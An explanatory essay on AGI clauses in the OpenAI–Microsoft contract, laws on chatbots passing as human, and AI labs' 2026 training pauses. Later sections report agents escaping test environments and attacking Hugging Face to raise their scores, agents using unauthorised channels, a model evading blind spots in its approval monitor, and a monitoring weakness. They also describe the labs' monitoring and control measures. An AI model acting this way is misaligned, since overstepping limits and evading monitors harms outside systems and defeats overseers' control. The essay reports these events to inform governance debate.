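Nothing in the announced terms required either company to stop research at AGI. In October, the companies extended Microsoft's licence to cover models that OpenAI would build after AGI, so both evidently expected OpenAI to keep building them. Microsoft had also gained the right to pursue AGI by itself or with other partners. The only limit on development was a cap on the computing power of models that Microsoft built for this purpose using OpenAI's technology, and the cap would have ended once AGI was declared.

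Large sums would have depended on the panel's answer. If OpenAI owed Microsoft a tenth of its revenue, and that revenue was $70 billion a year, OpenAI would save about $7 billion if the panel verified AGI one year sooner. Each company would have had good reason to hire experts who read "most economically valuable work" in its favor. The charter leaves open whether that phrase includes plumbing and nursing or only work at a computer. It also leaves open whether a system is better than people at a job if it is faster but occasionally makes a ruinous mistake.

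The approach of AGI was probably one of several causes of the revisions. The companies had strong reasons to remove such a clause before anyone tried to use it, and Microsoft's reported worry suggests that those reasons played a part. OpenAI also wanted Microsoft's support for its restructuring in October. The April terms allowed OpenAI to sell through any cloud provider, as The Decoder reported, and Exame connects them with OpenAI's plans to win more corporate customers and go public.

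On 3 September 2026, 129 days after the second revision, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the briefing on GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to an Axios report that Tech Trenches quotes. He said that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and added that he personally thought "we're there". A week earlier, *Time* had published an interview in which Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Under the original contract, a difference of opinion like this between Brockman and Altman could have decided whether Microsoft kept its rights, but by September it had no effect on them.

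If Brockman is right, the charter's promise may also have lapsed, because no rival can come close to AGI before OpenAI if OpenAI already has it.

### Economic work is not conversation

Both definitions of AGI concern economic value, and neither mentions conversation. A system could satisfy the charter by managing warehouses, writing software and auditing accounts better than people do, even if it always identified itself as a machine and so failed every Turing test. GPT-4.5 passed the test, but nobody supposed that it outperformed people at most jobs.

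Researchers know how to run the Turing test, which gives it one advantage over the charter's definition. OpenAI's GDPval, which covers economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, comes closer to that definition than the Turing test does. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI left GDPval out of both the launch announcement and the technical report for Astra, although it published many other scores. The omission doesn't show that Astra did badly. GDPval also sets single tasks, so even a very high score would not show that a system could do a whole job for months.

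### What a milestone needs before it can carry a consequence

The parties have to agree on a measure before they know whom the result will favour. They should specify the tasks, the human comparison group, the pass mark and the margin for chance. Suppose a contract defines AGI as beating professionals on more than half of a set of tasks, and examiners draw 500 of them at random. A system exactly as good as the professionals will score between about 46% and 54% in 19 draws out of 20. If billions of dollars depend on a score of 51%, the loser will demand another draw, so the contract must say whether the loser can have one.

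A measure that triggers a consequence has to track the reason for that consequence. Profit and a Turing test's win rate are both precise, but a regulator can't use either to tell how dangerous a system is. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This comes closer than the charter did to setting a point at which improvement should stop. To turn it into a rule, somebody would have to decide which abilities count and how to compare a machine's with a person's.

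Whoever judges whether a developer has reached AGI should gain nothing from either answer. OpenAI's board did not meet this condition under the original contract, and the panel announced in October 2025 was an improvement. But the panel could only check a declaration OpenAI chose to make. If OpenAI had reached AGI and kept quiet, perhaps to avoid public alarm or regulation, the announced terms gave the panel no power to open an inquiry. To catch a developer hiding its progress, a judge needs access to unreleased systems and the right to test them without being asked.

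A body with the power to stop a release can also act without any milestone. OpenAI's agreement with California preserves the authority of the nonprofit board's safety committee to halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested two delays. Its independence is limited, since Kolter is the only member of the nonprofit's board who doesn't also sit on the for-profit corporation's board. Even so, the committee has delayed models, which the charter's clause is not known to have done. But outsiders can't predict when the committee will intervene, or tell whether it should have.

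Finally, the expected penalty for ignoring the milestone has to exceed the gain, and somebody must be willing to enforce it. If a company would gain $10 billion by ignoring a rule and has a one-in-four chance of being punished, the penalty must exceed $40 billion to deter it. Microsoft would have had a strong reason to sue over its rights. The charter's promise is meant to benefit humanity in general, which can't sue OpenAI, so enforcement would probably depend on a public official deciding to act.

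A milestone meant to protect the public is more likely to last if the developers it binds cannot cancel it by themselves. Hugh Loebner could rewrite the rules of his prize alone, and OpenAI and Microsoft could jointly remove AGI from their contract, although people outside the two companies might have cared about the result. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general is harder to cancel, because neither side can end it without the other's written consent.

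## Laws on machines that can pass for human

Companies can't drop a law the way OpenAI and Microsoft dropped AGI from their contract. Lawmakers in California, the European Union and China have written laws about machines that people might mistake for humans. None requires a developer to stop improving a system that passes the Turing test. They mostly require someone to disclose that the machine is a machine, and China's rules also limit the relationships it can offer.

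### Red flags and counterfeit people

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, proposed a law on machines that can pass for human in *Turing's Red Flag* (2015), almost ten years before a language model passed the three-party Turing test. He named it after a British act of 1865 that required somebody to walk in front of a motor vehicle with a red flag. According to *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022), the law would forbid designing a machine to be mistaken for a human and would require a machine to identify itself as one at the start of any interaction. It would apply to driverless cars as well as chatbots, so that other drivers would know which cars were driving themselves.

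Some people thought it was too early for such a law. Walsh replied that Nevada had already legalised driverless cars in 2011 without requiring them to identify themselves. He also expected machines to fool people long before they could act like people, and GPT-4.5's result is evidence for this, since it passed by playing a shy teenager. He accepted that society might repeal the rule once AI became ordinary, as it had repealed a similar rule for cars. His proposal conflicts with Turing's game, as *The Meta-Turing Test* acknowledges, because a machine that identified itself would lose every round.

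The American philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted much harsher rules. In an essay for *The Atlantic* in May 2023, he called machines that pass for people "counterfeit people". Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes his demand that governments outlaw making them. He also wanted to ban passing them on, as with forged money. *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (Wadler, 2023) reproduces his argument, which starts from the idea that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed. Companies and governments that control people's attention, he argued, can control the people too. Counterfeit people would help them do this by distracting us and playing on our fears until we accepted our own subjugation.

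Dennett borrowed his remedy from banknotes, many of which carry a pattern that photocopiers recognise and refuse to copy. He wanted a similar hidden mark on AI output, which phones and computers could detect. He also wanted executives and their technicians to risk life in prison and billions in restitution, according to a passage in Aether Mug's *What's the Deal With Counterfeit People?*

The comparison with money is a good argument for punishing someone who passes a machine off as a person, but a weaker one against building the machine. A forged banknote has hardly any honest use, whereas a game studio may want a convincing character and a lonely person may knowingly choose a machine as a companion. Text is also harder to mark than a banknote because anyone can reword it. A label would address only part of Dennett's worry, since a machine labelled as one can still hold people's attention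 and exploit their fears.

### What the laws require

California's first law on the subject, in force since July 2019, covers automated online accounts, or "bots". It forbids using a bot to deceive people in California by misleading them about its artificial identity, with the aim of encouraging a sale or influencing a vote. Anyone who discloses that the account is a bot is not liable. Using a bot that pretends to be human only to chat doesn't break this law.

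The state's second law, SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship. *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025) requires a clear notice that the chatbot isn't human if "a reasonable person" would otherwise be misled. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI and repeat the reminder at least every three hours. Operators must also maintain a procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm.

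SB 243 comes closer than the other laws to using the Turing test as a threshold, but it doesn't set a passing score. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law doesn't specify how to apply the reasonable-person test. If three users in ten believed that a chatbot was human, a court would have to decide whether those three were unreasonable. An operator can avoid this dispute by showing the notice to every user, which costs very little.

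Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. That exception becomes harder to rely on as systems get better at imitating humans. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments made in 2026 kept that date but gave AI generators already on the market a few more months to meet a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on their output.

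On 10 April 2026, China's cyberspace regulator and four other agencies issued rules for services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction (full text in Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). Providers must tell users that they are talking to an AI, remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and show a prominent warning to anyone who seems to be growing dependent. They may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and they need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14.

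The Chinese rules regulate attachment as well as deception. Providers may not flatter users into emotional dependence or make replacing human company a goal of the service. If a user asks to leave, the service must end the conversation promptly.

| Law | In force since | Who must comply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | July 2019 | anyone who uses a bot to deceive | none of its own, but up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair-competition law |
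| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | operators of companion chatbot platforms | injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (chatbots) | August 2026 | providers of AI systems that interact directly with people | up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| China's rules on human-like services | July 2026 | providers of services to the public in China, and app stores | up to 200,000 yuan, and an order to stop the service |

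The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion as much as €600 million. If 10,000 Californians each showed that a violation had injured them, the operator would owe at least $10 million. China's largest fine is only about $30,000, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), and applies when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. That is a negligible amount for a company as large as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. But Chinese regulators can also close a service, and app stores must refuse apps that haven't completed the required safety assessment.

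The laws also differ on customer service, where people may talk to a machine without having chosen to. SB 243 excludes bots used only for customer service. China's new rules exclude them unless they involve continuing emotional interaction, although older Chinese rules still require providers to label AI content. A machine that passed for a bank clerk would fall under Article 50 in Europe, but California's bot law would cover it only if the bank meant to deceive the customer in order to make a sale.

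### What ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew

Companies began changing their chatbots before the Chinese rules took effect on 15 July. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen offered *agents*, here meaning characters with a fixed persona and tone, such as a tutor or a companion. Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* that the companies had made some of these agents and users had made others. Alibaba announced that it would disable Qwen's human-like and user-created agents on 10 July and its broader agent services on 15 July. ByteDance closed Doubao's agents on 15 July too. Tencent had removed user-built agents from its chatbot, Yuanbao, on 30 June.

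The chatbots themselves remained available. *Doubao, Qwen, and Yuanbao Took Down Their Agents* (2026) describes how the headlines led many people to think they would lose AI chat altogether, when the companies had removed only the public collection of characters that users had built. That description is slightly too narrow for Qwen, whose notice also covered its wider agent services.

Doubao users could still read their old conversations until 15 October, while Qwen users lost theirs at the shutdown. Article 16 of the rules requires providers to let users copy their chat histories, contrary to the claim in The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone* that users have no right to take their data with them. But Article 16 doesn't require a format that another app could use to revive the character, and it took effect five days after Qwen's human-like agents closed.

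Doubao's notice cited "product function adjustments" and didn't mention the rules, but the timing makes the rules the most likely cause. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) says Alibaba was taking its agents offline until it could work out how to comply. In Ma and Zhang's *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (2026), the industry analyst Liu Dingding suggested that the companies also wanted to spend less on a business with limited commercial prospects.

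No rule required ByteDance to stop offering companions to adults, and it continued to do so. It directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, where they could build a new character. Maoxiang had about 3.9 million monthly users in June, roughly 1% of Doubao's 382 million in May. ByteDance probably found it easier to check ages and watch for dependence in a small app than across millions of characters in China's most popular chatbot. There is no sign that Doubao or Qwen has brought the old characters back.

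### The demand for human-like companions

Nobody knows how many people lost an AI companion in July. ByteDance said in 2024 that users had created more than 8 million agents on Doubao, but many of those would have been study aids or copywriters, and the company hasn't updated the figure. Virtual boyfriends and girlfriends, unlicensed therapists and imitations of pop idols were among the most popular choices in Chinese chatbots, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*. The Next Web reports that Yan Yongqi, a 19-year-old student, said she and her virtual boyfriend on Doubao exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages over more than a year.

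People who write their own AI companion's personality know that it is a machine, so unlike a judge fooled in a Turing test, they learn nothing from a disclosure notice. Disclosure laws can therefore protect people from deception while barely reducing the demand for human-like companions, which may be why the Chinese rules go further than disclosure.

It isn't clear how much harm these companions do. In a survey of 612 users in mainland China, people who used companion apps more often were more attached to them, and those who were more attached reported less loneliness and greater wellbeing. The survey can't show whether the apps made people less lonely or whether less lonely people became more attached. Meanwhile, families in the United States have sued OpenAI and the companion company Character.AI, alleging that their chatbots encouraged dangerous dependence and, in some cases, led to suicide.

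Developers are still releasing new companions. Two days before the Chinese rules took effect, the games studio miHoYo released Olivia Lin on Steam, a companion presented as a Shanghai piano student who answers letters. People downloaded it more than 100,000 times within a day.

### Developers' own limits

Some developers limited how far their systems could pass as human before any law required it. Under Anthropic's published principles, for example, Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even if a business has given it another name and personality. But training a model to follow such a rule only sets a default. Some of Jones and Bergen's judges asked directly whether the other party was human, and GPT-4.5 still passed when it was instructed to seem human. Someone who downloads a model's weights can also train this behavior out of it.

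Mustafa Suleyman, who had proposed the million-dollar test and now runs Microsoft's AI division, argued for a broader limit in August 2025. In his essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he warned that developers could soon build systems that seemed conscious, whether or not they were. He feared that users would believe the illusion and campaign for the machines' rights and even citizenship. He wanted developers to build AI that presents itself only as AI and doesn't claim to have feelings or to suffer.

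Suleyman wanted to keep improving AI, making it as useful as possible with as few signs of consciousness as possible. He even wanted Microsoft to build AI companions. That balance will be difficult for any company whose customers like a warm personality, as OpenAI found when it had to restore GPT-4o.

### Better agents under the same rules

China's rules encourage technical progress, including work on algorithms and chips, and the development of companions for elderly people. Article 11 requires providers to update their training data regularly and keep improving the performance of their services.

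The companies that withdrew their characters have moved on to personal agents, which carry out tasks for the user. Alibaba said it was speeding up work on one for Qwen, according to City News Service's *Chinese Tech Giants Advance Ambitions in AI Personal Assistants*. Global Times' *Chinese tech giants accelerate development of personal AI agents* reported that Tencent launched one called LightVela in late September 2026. By November, ByteDance was preparing to release its own, codenamed Spell, which has a voice and animated avatars and can plan and carry out tasks across several apps. City News Service's *ByteDance Poised to Release AI Agent Beyond Mobile Assistant* adds that the company will invest up to $70 billion over three years to catch up with the leading American language models, and that its co-founder Zhang Yiming doesn't expect it to do so before 2029 or 2030.

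Work assistants fall outside the Chinese rules unless they provide continuing emotional interaction. An agent with a voice, a face and a long memory might start to provide it. If Spell did, ByteDance would have to add warnings and age checks or give it less personality. The company could still improve Spell's planning and programming as much as its engineers were able to.

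## The training pauses of 2026 and what set them off

The laws on human-like machines left developers free to train stronger models, but campaigners had been asking them to pause since March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers didn't quickly agree to one.

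No leading developer paused, and no government forced one to. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so complying with the request might have required little change from his company at first. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. In December, Google announced a version of its Gemini model that it said beat GPT-4 on most tests.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks the 2023 request for a six-month pause made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asks what anyone would have done with the extra months. Models then could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so he compares studying their faults to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about laboratory research, though Amodei ran one of the companies that would have had to pause. But legislators could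 have used the six months without a dangerous model to study.

The institute tried again in October 2025 with its Statement on Superintelligence, but developers kept training their systems. The statement called for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute published with the statement, 64% said that superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe or never be built, and only 5% wanted fast, unregulated development to continue. Poll answers commit respondents to nothing, and the institute had an interest in the result, but slanted wording can't easily explain so wide a gap.

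### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

By then the leading developers had written their own conditional stopping rules, called safety frameworks. In these, a company lists the abilities it considers dangerous, sets a threshold for each, and promises to have certain safeguards ready before it takes a model past that threshold. The abilities listed are usually helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyber attacks and automating AI research.

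OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for each ability, High and Critical. In the 2025 version, a model reaches High for AI research if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach Critical is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. A Critical finding can therefore halt training, but only if the safeguards aren't ready.

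Developers have usually declared that a model reached a capability threshold because they couldn't rule it out. Anthropic did this for biological and chemical weapons with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI followed with its ChatGPT agent two months later. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as being at the High level for cyber attack, according to the model's system card. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber attack. Neither company had announced a model at its threshold for automated AI research by early October.

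None of these thresholds concerns passing for a person. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion, the closest ability. OpenAI dropped persuasion on 15 April 2025, two weeks after Jones and Bergen reported that GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test. It had probably planned the change before then, but it would hardly have gone ahead if the result had alarmed it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now has an entry for harmful manipulation, which is a different ability, since a model can seem human without changing anybody's mind.

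Anthropic had made the plainest promise, in its 2023 policy, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic had never announced a training pause under the old pledge, but it paused some of its training within six months of dropping the pledge.

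### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped from their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did it to score higher on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

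OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then reviewed each job before letting it resume. It also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased prototype involved, which it had never meant to sell (OpenAI, 2026), but continued work on other models.

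A second trigger followed on 7 August, when OpenAI decided that Astra, then unreleased, might have Critical cyber capability. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety. OpenAI had, however, temporarily stopped using one long-running model internally after the model learnt to work around blind spots in the system that approved its actions. It then rebuilt its monitoring to judge whole sequences of actions, because each step could look acceptable alone.

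OpenAI used the August pause mainly to isolate its training environments from the internet and to extend its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine what the model did and why. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches.

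OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing Astra to customers on 3 September, 27 days after it first suspected Critical capability. Only a small group of testers got the full cyber abilities. The threshold made OpenAI add safeguards, as the framework intended, and was never meant to end work on stronger models.

### Anthropic's pause in August

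Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached real outside systems from misconfigured test environments. It announced in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside firms and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. According to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), it also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. Customers would have noticed little, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

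Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". His criticism is hard to answer because Anthropic had no published rule that required its pause or specified when it should end.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research agents exploited a configuration error during training and gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. In July, OpenAI had needed days to trace an attack to its own agents. The September incident was much smaller, so the two aren't fully comparable, but the faster response suggests that the work done in August had improved detection. The agent still escaped, even though its training already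 penalised such behaviour.

OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models but kept ChatGPT and the API running. It announced the pause on 25 September, a few hours after disclosing that its agents had also exceeded their instructions on US government websites during the summer. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* therefore linked the pause to those incidents, but OpenAI said the escape of 20 September triggered it. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to need more pauses as the technology advanced.

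The company tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It abandoned the training run in which the escape had happened and planned a new one with more measures against such behaviour. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort.

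OpenAI also decided for itself when its condition had been met, and it didn't disclose the restart until 23 October. For three weeks, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had paused training, stopped for good, or was training as usual. A day before the disclosure, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards on its working systems, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

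On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October and had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Fifty days later the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic thought certain later models might never reach the public, because they were more capable and harder to control. Keeping a model private would not mean stopping development, because a laboratory could still use it to build the next one, with fewer outsiders able to see the results.

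### Who asked for a slowdown, and who refused

Many of the people building these systems wanted a slowdown, but their companies couldn't arrange one alone because a rival might carry on. By 30 July more than 1,100 employees of the leading laboratories, Amodei among them, had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the approaching "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that quickly followed. Some critics suspected the companies of wanting rules that would shut out competitors, some thought the signatories naive about China, and others asked why an industry needed the government's help to stop its own work.

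Amodei's September essay argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of agents might do without being asked. He feared that in six to twelve months, a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on common limits, and that governments then seek a deal with authoritarian states. But he stated explicitly that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to have time to make each model safe before moving on to the next.

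Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind supported him, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security, evidently as a sign that companies could make such decisions separately.

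President Trump rejected the idea outright. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", along with the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to hold back China. Trump did accept some oversight. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it does not require anyone to slow down.

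### A delay without an incident

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from text. The company had decided it needed better protection against theft of the model's weights, and better *alignment*, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. He said no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay. The company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

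During the pause, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and fixed over 18,000 security issues. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

Earlier in November, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92, or about 77% more than in a full year at the old pace. The delay therefore slows the company, but not to its 2025 speed. It didn't frighten investors either. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports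 that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although newly listed shares move for many reasons.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Even if training a new model took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, which would allow only four to six. A new generation currently takes months, so the 14-day wait slows development little. It would matter more if the process became very fast, but Anthropic can shorten or drop it at any time.

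| Developer and date | Trigger | What it halted | How long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | agents attacked Hugging Face | research runs with code or internet tools | varied by job | jobs resumed one by one |
| OpenAI, by August | the same attack, and possible Critical cyber capability | reinforcement learning on models for release, and its largest planned run | two weeks, and until 28 August | Astra's release on 3 September |
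| Anthropic, by August | agents reached outside systems | outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | several weeks | Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
| OpenAI, September | an agent gained internet access | training, evaluation and tool use for its top models | 11 days | training resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI, September | poor results in safety tests | release of GPT-6.1 Astra | not released by late November | GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
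| Anthropic, November | no incident | pretraining of its next model | at least six weeks | due to start in January |

Human-like conversation didn't set off any of these halts. The agents that alarmed OpenAI and Anthropic were writing code and using tools, and most of them weren't talking to a person.

### From pauses to a ceiling

OpenAI's leaders moved closer to a general stopping rule in November, when Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on a level of capability that none would exceed until they could monitor their models better. He suggested measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, which is the loss from the Chinchilla formula expressed as a number of equally likely tokens. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, equivalent to choosing among 2.7 and 2.5 tokens. Pachocki thinks unknown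 new abilities may appear at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, or about two tokens, though this range is not the limit he wants.

Unlike a Turing test, perplexity can still show improvement after a model passes for human. But developers use different data, so their figures are comparable only if they test their models on a common sample. Later training, such as reinforcement learning, can also make a model much more capable, and the perplexity measured after pretraining doesn't reflect that gain. Pachocki accepts both problems and wants to combine several measures.

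Altman and Brockman supported a ceiling in their essay of 30 November, and wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. They also said that the September pause had carried a "real competitive cost", and that OpenAI didn't know whether its rivals followed comparable standards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI will publish its perplexity figures over time. Nobody had agreed to a ceiling by early December.

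In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but he named no test for when that condition would be met.

### Was the July attack a fire alarm?

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no event would serve as a fire alarm for AGI. He began with a 1960s experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. When a student sat with two actors who ignored it, only 10% did. People check how others are reacting before deciding that something is an emergency, and everyone who is checking looks calm. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm works mainly by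 letting everybody know that everybody else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He expected the signs of approaching AGI to remain open to argument, like smoke under a door, so they would never have this effect.

The muted reaction to GPT-4.5 passing the Turing test fits this argument, but the July attack had a much stronger effect. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Within ten days of OpenAI tracing the attack to its own agents, more than a thousand people in the industry had signed a request for a slowdown that might have embarrassed them a year earlier. To that extent, Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about whether an event could make such a request respectable.

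He was right that the evidence would remain open to dispute. Alberto notes that the summer's incidents could point to uncontrollable technology or to plain negligence, and governments that knew about them still refused to slow down. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It doesn't explain why nobody acted on them, so the cause may have been poor procedures more than people waiting for one another.

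Yudkowsky was also writing about a different danger. He wanted to know what would convince people that AGI was near, whereas the attack showed that existing agents could escape from their test environments. Engineers can repair a faulty environment, so it makes sense to pause until they have. A developer would stop for good only if it believed that no repair could ever be enough, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had concluded that.

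Katja Grace replied to Yudkowsky in 2021 that people often act on a danger without any single alarm, as evidence and discussion accumulate. Anthropic's six-week delay in November gives her view some support, because no new incident forced it. But the delay came four months after the attack on Hugging Face, when Anthropic's rivals were also calling for caution, and the company might not have delayed in a quieter year.
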